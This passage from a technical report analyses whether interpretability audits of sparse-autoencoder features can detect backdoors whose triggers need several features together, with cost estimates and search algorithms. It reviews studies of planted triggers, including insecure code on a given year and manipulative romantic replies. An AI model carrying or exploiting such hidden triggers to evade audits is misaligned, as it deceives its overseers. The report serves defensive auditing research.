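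If all three hold, the inspector approves every feature and misses the behaviour. An inspector who reads enough text should eventually come across the combination, which makes the third premise look the easiest to attack, but the combination can be very rare. If the k features are independent and each is active on a share p of tokens, all of them are active together on only a share pᵏ. The table shows how many tokens it takes, on average, for the combination to appear once.

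| Each feature is active on one token in | Two features | Three features | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 10¹⁶ |
| 128,000 | 16 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |

Such events barely affect averages, as with the rare connections and ANDs discussed earlier. If the behaviour raises the loss by 5 nats whenever it occurs, and needs two features of average frequency in the 30-million-feature dictionary, the average loss rises by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. The phi correlation between either feature and the behaviour is about √p, or 0.003, where p is the feature's frequency.

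Real features are not independent. A trigger that a test is likely to miss can still occur many times in use. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 claims a federal job, and that one in 100 of those asks for a policy position. A test with 10,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of including the combination at least once. At the same rate, a service that answers a billion prompts would receive it about 10,000 times.

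### Something must compute the combination

The main reply is that the model itself has to combine the features, and an inspector can look for the result. Suppose a harmful token's logit starts 3 below its only rival's, and each of two features raises it by 2. Neither feature alone changes which token is more likely, but the two together do. No neuron has to detect that both are on, because the change happens when the final logits are compared. An inspector who measures logits instead of reading finished text would see that each feature favours the harmful token.

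If the features' effects on the logits don't add up, a nonlinear step inside the model must have combined the features, and some activation after that step differs from what their separate effects would predict. A dictionary may represent this difference as a single feature, like the lookup feature that Ameisen and colleagues found for numbers ending in 6 and 9. The inspector could then find the behaviour by examining one feature.

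Some of the best evidence about this comes from Gaperon, a family of language models with planted, harmless triggers. One three-word phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers disrupted the phrase with noise, restored the original activations one component at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

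They found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the whole phrase onto its last token. The ten most important heads together account for only about 20 to 25 percent of the effect, and no single head accounts for more than about 3 percent. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the MLP in the last layer converts it into higher logits for French words. Corrupting the activation on the phrase's last token, at any layer, removes the trigger's effect but also damages the model's other abilities.

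The model therefore computes the combination at an identifiable place. But in most of the middle and late layers, a probe trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English, so an inspector looking there for signs of French would have missed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, but they are cautious because that direction is poorly defined in those layers.

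In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) then trained sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. When the training text included the triggers, some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests almost perfectly. Many had little influence on the behaviour, especially those in the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Removing selected residual-stream features at layer 15 had a much larger effect, cutting the rate of French continuations from 82 to 3 percent in one dictionary.

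In the last layer, the best feature for the French trigger mostly promoted common French words, and removing the selected features did not stop the switch to French. The combination's result was visible there, but it looked like ordinary French. A harmful trigger could similarly activate a capability that the model also uses for legitimate purposes, such as writing code. An inspector would have no reason to reject the feature for that capability, because the problem lies in what activates it.

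### When the dictionary has no such feature

The reply also assumes that the dictionary contains a feature for the result. Dictionaries learn from samples of text, and the combination may rarely occur in those samples. In the simplest model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, adding a feature for a concept lowers the training loss in proportion to how often the concept occurs, so the best dictionary of n features covers the n most common concepts.

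Under the Zipf frequencies used earlier, a combination that occurs once in 16 billion tokens would rank about 250 billionth, far too rare for a dictionary with 30 million features to capture. Concepts that span several dimensions could make this worse. In one of the paper's simulations, a single common concept of this kind took up most of the dictionary, so that 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. The paper leaves open whether real dictionaries behave this way.

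Antoun and colleagues trained some dictionaries on text without the triggers. This resembles an audit by someone who suspects a hidden behaviour but doesn't know what triggers it. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, these dictionaries still had features that responded to the triggers fairly reliably, with best F1 scores of 82 percent for the French trigger and 91 percent for the German one. However, the researchers found those features by comparing triggered prompts with others, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

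Amplifying residual-stream features from the same training condition, without any trigger, made the model write French 91 percent of the time, or German 93 percent of the time. The triggers work up to 99 percent of the time in the original models, but when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these dictionaries' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16 percent of the time and the German trigger never did. The dictionaries had features for producing each language but had lost much of the connection from the trigger to the language. Most of the signal that an inspector should look for, according to the reply, was in the reconstruction error.

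A missing concept can also reappear as a combination of existing features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) left images of one class, a fish called the tench, out of a dictionary's training data. The dictionary's other features could still detect the tench, though less well, and detection of the other nine classes barely changed. The inspector then again faces familiar features whose combination has a meaning that none of them has alone.

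Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself may help. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gives a particular year. Kumar then trained a dictionary on the differences between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, and it scored 0.40 on Kumar's measure of how well a feature isolates the behaviour. This is the highest possible score here, because Kumar counts a feature as active on only 5 percent of the test samples, while 20 percent contained the trigger. A joint dictionary of both versions' activations mostly scored below 0.02. But the trigger had only one part, and the method requires a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared.

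### Testing the parts separately

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a model. *LoRAScan* (2026) notes that some backdoors act only when every part of a multi-part trigger is present, so incomplete combinations look harmless. Testing the parts separately therefore won't reveal such a backdoor in the model's outputs. There is some evidence that looking inside the model can work better.

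Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The copy learns the ordinary computation but is trained on no examples of the hidden one, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. To look for such prompts, the researchers rank 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the models differ.

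For the model with the political slant, the complete trigger scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Groups of prompts that matched only half of the trigger, either education policy or a claim to be a civil rights lawyer, scored about 3 standard deviations above the average group, which put them in the top 5 percent. An auditor could therefore concentrate on the 325 pairs among the top 26 groups instead of all 133,903 pairs among the 518 groups, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this step.

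These results may make the problem look easier than it is. The researchers trained the model on examples near the trigger, which may have left traces in both halves. They also chose a few of the 518 groups for their closeness to a trigger. They expect the method to be much less useful for arbitrary triggers, such as a meaningless string of characters, because no related prompts would help reveal them. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

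Other methods flag a triggered input when it arrives, instead of searching for the trigger in advance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) finds that detectors based on a model's internal activations work well on a simple trigger once the model has learned it thoroughly, but less well on a complex one that depends on context. The paper's own detector was nearly perfect on both. Such methods could protect a model in use, but they would not show an auditor beforehand which combination is dangerous.

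Combining images with text can cause harm without anyone planting a trigger. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) studies 167 pairs of an image and a prompt that are harmless separately but harmful together. It divides the model's internal representation into the effect of the image, the effect of the prompt and their interaction. It shows that a simple comparison between harmful and harmless pairs includes three fifths of each separate effect, so a detector built from that comparison would respond partly to the image or the prompt alone.

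Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, looked for the interaction in dictionary features. They compared each feature's activation on an image-text pair with its activations on the image alone and the text alone, which is close to a finite difference. In LlavaGuard, a model trained to judge whether images are safe, a classifier based on these interactions was 98 percent accurate on new groups of examples, while one using the ordinary activations was 33 percent accurate. In the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B, the interaction-based classifier was only 64 percent accurate and gave about the same score without the image.

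The LlavaGuard result shows that learned features can reveal interactions, at least when researchers have labelled examples of the harmful combinations. Deleting 5 percent of the features chosen by a search using such examples removed the signal for hidden harm from a classifier based on the features. But suppressing the top-ranked feature alone also disrupted classification of harmless examples. Finding a feature that responds to a combination is thus easier than finding one that an inspector can safely remove.

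Larger auditing studies don't yet settle the question. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates them. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether the results apply to behaviours that arise naturally. None of the studies in this section plants a behaviour that needs several known dictionary features and then checks whether an audit of single features misses it. The evidence on learned features is therefore thin, and the claim that such an audit would fail rests mainly on theoretical argument.

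### How many conditions software faults need

Software testers have faced a similar problem for decades. A program with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values has 10²⁰ possible settings, far too many to try. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions must hold at once for a real program to fail.

Researchers reviewed medical device recalls, bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, and 329 error reports from a NASA data system, among other sources. In the medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have found 97 percent of the faults, and no fault needed more than four conditions. In the browser and the server, one or two conditions caused more than 70 percent of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. NIST has since extended this work, and its *Our Research Program*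 reports the same limit of six across thousands of failure reports.

If six is a real limit, testing every combination of up to six settings is almost as good as testing everything. Testers do this with a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of a chosen size appears at least once. One test with 20 inputs covers 190 pairs and 4,845 combinations of four. Covering every combination of four values in the 20-input program therefore takes about 20,000 tests, instead of the 48 million needed to test each combination separately.

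Failure reports cover only the faults that someone found and explained. Only 109 of 342 medical recalls included enough detail to count the conditions involved. A fault that needs ten rare conditions might never appear in the reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly addresses this gap. It reports that in several studies, tests covering sets of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But exhaustive testing is possible only for small programs, and a person who plants a trigger in a language model can choose how many parts the trigger has.

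The number of features a combination needs also can't be guessed from single features. *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) used covering methods to explain why a classifier would call a tortoise a reptile, based on a database that describes animals by 16 attributes. No single attribute or pair was unique to reptiles, but several triples were, such as being toothless, four-legged and not aquatic. The three attributes that individually best distinguished reptiles were being toothless, four-legged and about the size of a cat, but many other animals had all three.

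### Covering every combination of features

If an inspector could switch 30 million features on and off freely, covering every combination of a few features would take surprisingly few tests. Suppose that each test turns every feature on or off at random with equal probability. A given pair has four possible states (both on, both off, or only one of the two on), and a test misses a particular state with probability 3/4. After N tests, the expected number of states that no test has covered is

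4 × C(n, 2) × (3/4)ᴺ

which falls to one after about 120 tests. For sets of k features, the number of states is 2ᵏ × C(n, k), and the table shows how the number of tests grows.

| Size of the set | States to cover | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | About 120 |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10²² | About 390 |
| 4 | 5.4 × 10²⁹ | About 1,060 |
| 6 | 6.5 × 10⁴³ | About 6,400 |

So few tests are enough because each one covers one state of every pair at once. But each test turns on about 15 million features instead of the usual 235, and as noted earlier, we would then learn little from the output about how the model handles text. The next table shows the minimum number of tests needed to turn on both features in every pair at least once, if each test turns on only s features.

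| Features on per test (s) | Pairs on together in each test | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 235 | 27,495 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9.0 × 10⁸ |
| 15 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4 |

In every row, the two numbers multiply to 4.5 × 10¹⁴, the number of pairs in the dictionary. Sparsity reduces the number of pairs on each token, but it increases the number of tokens needed to cover all pairs by the same factor. These minimums assume that no pair repeats, but pairs of common features recur in real text, so the number of tokens needed is much higher.

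An inspector could also count two features as occurring together if both are active anywhere in the same context. If no feature repeated within a context of 1,000 tokens, about 16,000 contexts would be enough in principle to cover every pair. But if the model misbehaved in one context, the inspector would have to find out which of its 28 billion pairs was responsible. If the model didn't misbehave, the context might still contain a harmful pair whose effect was suppressed by another active feature.

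Testers can also activate the right combination and still miss the problem if nobody recognises the output as wrong. Software testers normally compare each output with a known correct one, called a test oracle, but many questions to a language model have no single correct answer. Haselhorst and colleagues trained another model to become inappropriately romantic with emotionally vulnerable users, and warn that a careless reader could mistake its replies for ordinary flattery.

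## What it costs to examine every pair or triple

An inspector who can't rely on an audit of single features could try to examine every pair instead. The resources this takes depend on whether the inspector calculates the virtual weight between two features, stores it, runs the model to measure their interaction, or has a language model describe what they do together. Unless a source is named, the calculations in this section are this report's own and assume a dictionary of 30 million features and a model width of 4,096.

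### Calculating and storing the weights

Calculating one virtual weight takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. A table with a row and a column for every feature has 9 × 10¹⁴ entries, so filling it takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the H100's peak rate on dense multiplication, would finish in roughly two hours. Half of the table is unnecessary, because virtual weights run only from earlier layers to later ones.

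This covers only the direct connections. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a path through attention heads also has a fixed weight, which the attention pattern scales on each prompt. Each head and each chain of heads needs its own table. For a model with 1,000 heads, computing the tables for single heads would take up to 85 days on one chip. The tables for chains of two heads would take up to 117 years on one chip, or about four days on 10,000.

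The table of direct connections takes up 3.6 petabytes at four bytes per number, but the inspector doesn't have to store it. A program can calculate the table one block at a time and save only the weights above a cutoff. With a cutoff of five standard deviations, 260 million pairs are expected to pass by chance, and a list of them with their weights takes up 3 gigabytes.

Storing one number for every triple would take 18 zettabytes, five million times as much as the full table of pairs. A triple has no virtual weight, so the block-by-block method doesn't help, and each number would have to come from running the model.

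### Running the model on each pair

The finite difference for a pair takes four runs, but pairs on the same token can share most of them. For the 235 features active on an average token, the inspector needs about one run per pair: one with nothing removed, 235 with one feature removed and 27,495 with two removed.

Testing all 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs, each on one prompt, would take 1.4 years at ten million runs per second. If a model has 100 billion parameters and uses each for one multiplication and one addition per token, a run on a 100-token prompt takes 2 × 10¹³ operations, so ten million runs per second would occupy 200,000 chips. The whole test would take about a billion times as many operations as calculating the virtual weights. Testing every triple at the same rate would take 14 million years.

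Causal tests therefore take much more compute than calculating linear weights. Olah and colleagues suggest applying causal tests to a small number of weights, as a check on scores that take less compute. A random sample can also put an upper bound on how common interactions are. If an inspector tested a million random pairs and none interacted, the share of interacting pairs would be below three in a million with 95 percent confidence. That would still allow up to 1.35 billion interacting pairs, and the sample would not show which they are.

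### Paying for labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, measured the cost of having GPT-4o mini describe a dictionary feature. A single call, based on the texts where the feature is most active, costs $0.0002. A longer procedure, which proposes several descriptions and tests them on new texts, makes 13 calls and costs $0.0061. They estimate that the longer procedure would cost $0.124 with GPT-5.4, but this may be too low, since their estimate for GPT-4o mini is a third of the cost they measured.

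| Method | Per feature | All 30 million features | All pairs at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $6,000 | $90 billion |
| Repeated testing, GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $183,000 | $2.7 trillion |
| Repeated testing, GPT-5.4 (estimated) | $0.124 | $3.7 million | $56 trillion |

Labelling a pair would probably cost more than labelling a single feature, because the labelling model would need to see texts for each feature and for the two together. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) divides the cost into input tokens (the instructions and example texts) and output tokens (the description). Reusing the instructions across calls lowers the input cost. But at GPT-4o mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens, 20-token descriptions of all pairs would cost $5.4 billion, even if the input were free.

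It isn't clear that the longer procedure is worth the extra work. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined description ranked best for about 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini and 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But each original description was ranked against up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank best 80 percent of the time.

### The same sums for a billion features

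Olah and colleagues, discussing the size of Anthropic's dictionaries in 2025, wrote that "we worry we will ultimately need billions" of features. A dictionary of one billion features is about 33 times as large as one of 30 million, so examining every pair would take about 1,100 times as much work, and examining every triple about 37,000 times as much.

| Task | 30 million features | 1 billion features |
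|---|---|---|
| Calculate all virtual weights on one chip | 2 hours | 95 days |
| Store them | 3.6 petabytes | 4 exabytes |
| Store one number per triple | 18 zettabytes | 670,000 zettabytes |
| Run the model once per pair, at ten million runs per second | 1.4 years | 1,600 years |
| Label each pair with one call | $90 billion | $100 trillion |

Calculating the weights remains practical, since a thousand chips would finish in just over two hours. The other costs will fall as chips and models get cheaper, but a tenfold drop in price only allows a dictionary about three times as large.

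### Counting co-active pairs with a sketch

A program can avoid the full table by keeping approximate counts of how often pairs are active together as it reads text. It stores them in a sketch, a small table of counters that replaces a much larger one. For every active pair on a token, the program adds 1 to one counter in each of several rows. A hash function, a fixed rule that scatters pairs over the counters, determines which counter. Many pairs share each counter, so a counter can be higher than a pair's true count but never lower. Each row scatters the pairs differently, so the smallest of a pair's counters gives the best estimate.

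In a billion tokens, active pairs occur about 2.7 × 10¹³ times. Five rows of 10¹¹ counters each take 2 terabytes, compared with 1.8 petabytes for an exact count of every pair. The estimate for any given pair would be too high by less than about 750, with a probability above 99 percent. But even 0.7 percent of all pairs is 3 trillion, so a great many estimates could be off by more than that, and the inspector would have to recount the pairs that appear most frequent exactly on a second pass through the text.

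Dense features fill the counters with common pairs, so it makes sense to count their pairs separately. Storing an exact count for every pair that includes one of the 150 densest features takes only 18 gigabytes.

*A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen, 2015) describes a method by Rasmus Pagh that counts pairs without listing them. It gives each feature a random sign and a random position on a ring of counters. A fast Fourier transform then adds all the active pairs at once, each to the counter at the sum of its two positions. Listing is quicker for the 27,495 pairs among 235 active features, but Pagh's method could be quicker for the 28 billion pairs within a context of 1,000 tokens. Its error grows with the combined size of all the counts, so common pairs make rare ones hard to detect.

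Both methods work only if the pairs that matter are common. A feature of average frequency is active on about 7,800 of a billion tokens, so the sketch above would reliably find two such features only if they were active together on at least about a tenth of those tokens. It would miss a conjunctive trigger that occurs only a few times in the sample. Like any count of co-active pairs, it would also miss inhibition.

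### Keeping only the strongest partners

Another shortcut is to keep only each feature's strongest virtual weights. Storing 100 partners for each of 30 million features takes 24 gigabytes. The inspector can then test only pairs of features that feed the same target. With 100 inputs per feature, there are at most 1.5 × 10¹¹ such pairs, or one in 3,000 of all possible pairs. Running the model once on each would take about four hours at ten million runs per second, and labelling each with one call would cost $30 million.

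With 30 million features, the simplest way to find the strongest partners is to calculate every weight. With a billion, a nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the closest directions without comparing all of them, becomes more attractive. One common method, locality-sensitive hashing, draws random planes through the space and records which side of each plane a feature's direction lies on. Similar directions usually get similar records, so the program compares only features whose records match.

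This works well for strong overlaps but poorly for weak ones. Two unrelated directions lie on the same side of a random plane 50 percent of the time, and two with an overlap of 0.125, the strict cutoff discussed earlier, do so 54 percent of the time. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018) notes that hashing needs close to n² steps when correlations are weak. To find one correlated pair among random ones, the best method of this type takes about n^(2/(1+ρ)) steps, where ρ is the correlation between the pair's two records. This gives n^1.5 steps for an overlap of 0.5 and n^1.85 for an overlap of 0.125.

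A short list of partners is useful only if the real connections are the largest ones. In the toy network of Olah and colleagues, a list of the largest connections would include some accidental ones and leave out some real ones. If a feature adds up a thousand weak inputs, a list of 100 would omit nine tenths of them. Ranking by TWERA instead of raw weight makes the list depend on a text sample again.

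### Restricting the search to one domain

For their addition study, Ameisen and colleagues wrote prompts for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least 10 prompts. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 of 10 million features.

These features have 4.3 million pairs and 4.2 billion triples. All the virtual weights fit in 34 megabytes. At the rates used above, running the model once per pair would take less than half a second, and once per triple about seven minutes, so even causal tests of every triple are feasible for a problem of this size. Labels would cost about $860 for the pairs and $840,000 for the triples.

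However, the cutoff would also remove rare combinations that an inspector looking for conjunctive triggers would want to keep. A feature active only when the sum is 5 would respond to six of the prompts, and a feature specific to 36 + 59 would respond to one. Lowering the cutoff to one prompt would keep both features but make the list longer.

The larger assumption is that the inspector knows which domain of prompts to examine. This is true for addition, where the domain is obvious and the inspector can write out every prompt, but an inspector searching for a hidden behaviour has to find the domain as well.

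Checking one domain at a time doesn't solve this, because it misses pairs that span two domains. Suppose 30 million features fall into 10,000 domains of 3,000 features each. The pairs within domains number 4.5 × 10¹⁰, only one in 10,000 of all pairs. A trigger that combines a feature for federal employees with one for a particular programming language would probably span two domains. Checking across every pair of domains as well would bring the count back to all possible pairs.

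### Finding correlated pairs without comparing them all

Some algorithms can find a few strongly correlated pairs among n records without comparing every pair. The standard version of this task is the light bulb problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1988. In it, n light bulbs blink at random and independently, except for two that tend to match, and the goal is to identify those two from a record of when each bulb was on. Here, the bulbs are features, and the record shows when each feature was active across a sample of tokens.

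Alman and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem*, explain that a number of observations proportional to log n is enough. The difficulty is computing time, because comparing every pair takes about n² steps. In 2012 Gregory Valiant found a method that needs far fewer, however weak the correlation, provided that it is constant and the other pairs are nearly uncorrelated. Karppa and colleagues made it faster. Their version works as follows, with numbers for 30 million features:

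1. Replace each record with products of p of its entries at a time. This raises every correlation to the power p. With p = 3, correlations of 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.001 and 0.000001, so the stronger one stands out 1,000-fold instead of 10-fold. The new records are very long, so the method keeps only a sample of the products.
2. Divide the features at random into about 97,000 blocks of 311 and add up the records in each block, with a random sign for each feature.
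3. Multiply the matrices of block totals. This gives one number for each pair of blocks, or 9.3 billion numbers instead of 9 × 10¹⁴.
4. If the number for two blocks is large, compare the 97,000 or so pairs of features between them directly.

Step 3 takes most of the time. Multiplying two matrices with n^(2/3) rows and columns takes n^(2ω/3) operations, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, so any improvement in the upper bound on ω also speeds up this search.

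In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the upper bound on ω to 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm that achieves this exponent for integer matrices. In November, OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, so ω is exactly 9/4. The table shows how this changes the number of steps when the other pairs are almost uncorrelated.

| Method | With ω ≈ 2.371, the best bound in 2024 | With ω = 9/4 | If ω had been 2 |
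|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing every pair | n² | n² | n² |
| Gregory Valiant | n^1.61 | n^1.57 | n^1.50 |
| Karppa and colleagues | n^1.58 | n^1.50 | n^1.33 |

The upper bound improved both methods, and the lower bound rules out the last column. Karppa and colleagues had hoped an exponent of 4/3 might be possible, which required ω = 2.

Matrices that aren't square give them no way around this in the best case. Uznański (2026), in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, shows that multiplying an n × n^k matrix by an n^k × n matrix takes about n^(1 + k + 1/(4k)) steps when k is at least 1/2. Combining this with the general formula of Karppa and colleagues gives the exponent

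(3 + log ρ / log τ) / 2

where ρ is the correlation of the pairs the inspector wants and τ is the highest correlation among the rest. It approaches 1.5 as τ approaches zero, and at that point the matrices are square. For ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01 it is 1.75, slightly better than the 1.8 that square matrices give. The closer the two correlations are, the closer the exponent is to 2. Karppa and colleagues explain that no algorithm can avoid this, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard logic problems are.

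Alman and Zhang offer a possible way to get the exponent below 1.5. The search only has to detect one unusually large entry, so it doesn't need an exact matrix product. They use operations that omit some terms of the product and add some wrong ones, but need fewer multiplications. For 2 × 2 matrices, theirs needs 5 multiplications instead of the 7 needed for an exact product. The lower bound on ω applies to exact products, so it does not directly limit their method. Nobody has yet used the approach to beat the best known exponent.

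### What the faster search needs

The search saves time only if few pairs are correlated above the background. With more than about 9.3 billion such pairs, or one in 48,000, comparing the features in the flagged blocks would take longer than comparing every pair from the start. Topics cause many weak correlations. In the earlier example with 1,000 topics, each pair of features in the same topic has a correlation of about 0.008, so an inspector would have to treat that as background and look only for pairs well above it.

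The method also needs the information in each record to be spread evenly, as it is when a bulb is on half the time. A typical feature is active on one token in 128,000, and those few tokens contain nearly all the useful information, so a random sample of entries would usually miss them. The inspector can use random planes to turn each record into a list of plus and minus ones that spreads the information evenly, but this weakens the correlations.

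The same search can find interactions as well as co-active pairs. Suppose a behaviour depends on the XOR of two unknown features, and the inspector has recorded it on many random settings of the features, using 1 for on and −1 for off. Multiplying one feature's record by the behaviour's record gives the other feature's record, so the pair appears as two matching bulbs. An AND appears the same way, but with a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1. For a noisy XOR of k features, Karppa and colleagues need about n^(ωk/3) steps, or n^(0.79k), which has since fallen to n^(0.75k). But, like most of the theory of Boolean functions described earlier, this assumes that each feature is on half the time.

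At realistic sizes, these methods probably save no time. The algorithms that achieve ω = 9/4 are faster only for enormous matrices, and Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, expects no change to practical computing. With Strassen's 1969 method, which is usable in practice, the light bulb exponent is 1.872. Alman and Zhang lower it to 1.797 with their 2 × 2 operation. For 30 million features, these exponents reduce the n² comparisons by factors of about 9 and 33. But Karppa and colleagues' algorithm repeats its steps (log n)² times, or about 300 times here, to be nearly certain of finding every pair. Fewer repetitions might be enough in practice, but they write that their heavier use of fast matrix multiplication arguably goes "in the wrong direction" for a practical method. For virtual weights among 30 million features, it is hard to improve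 on the two-hour direct calculation.
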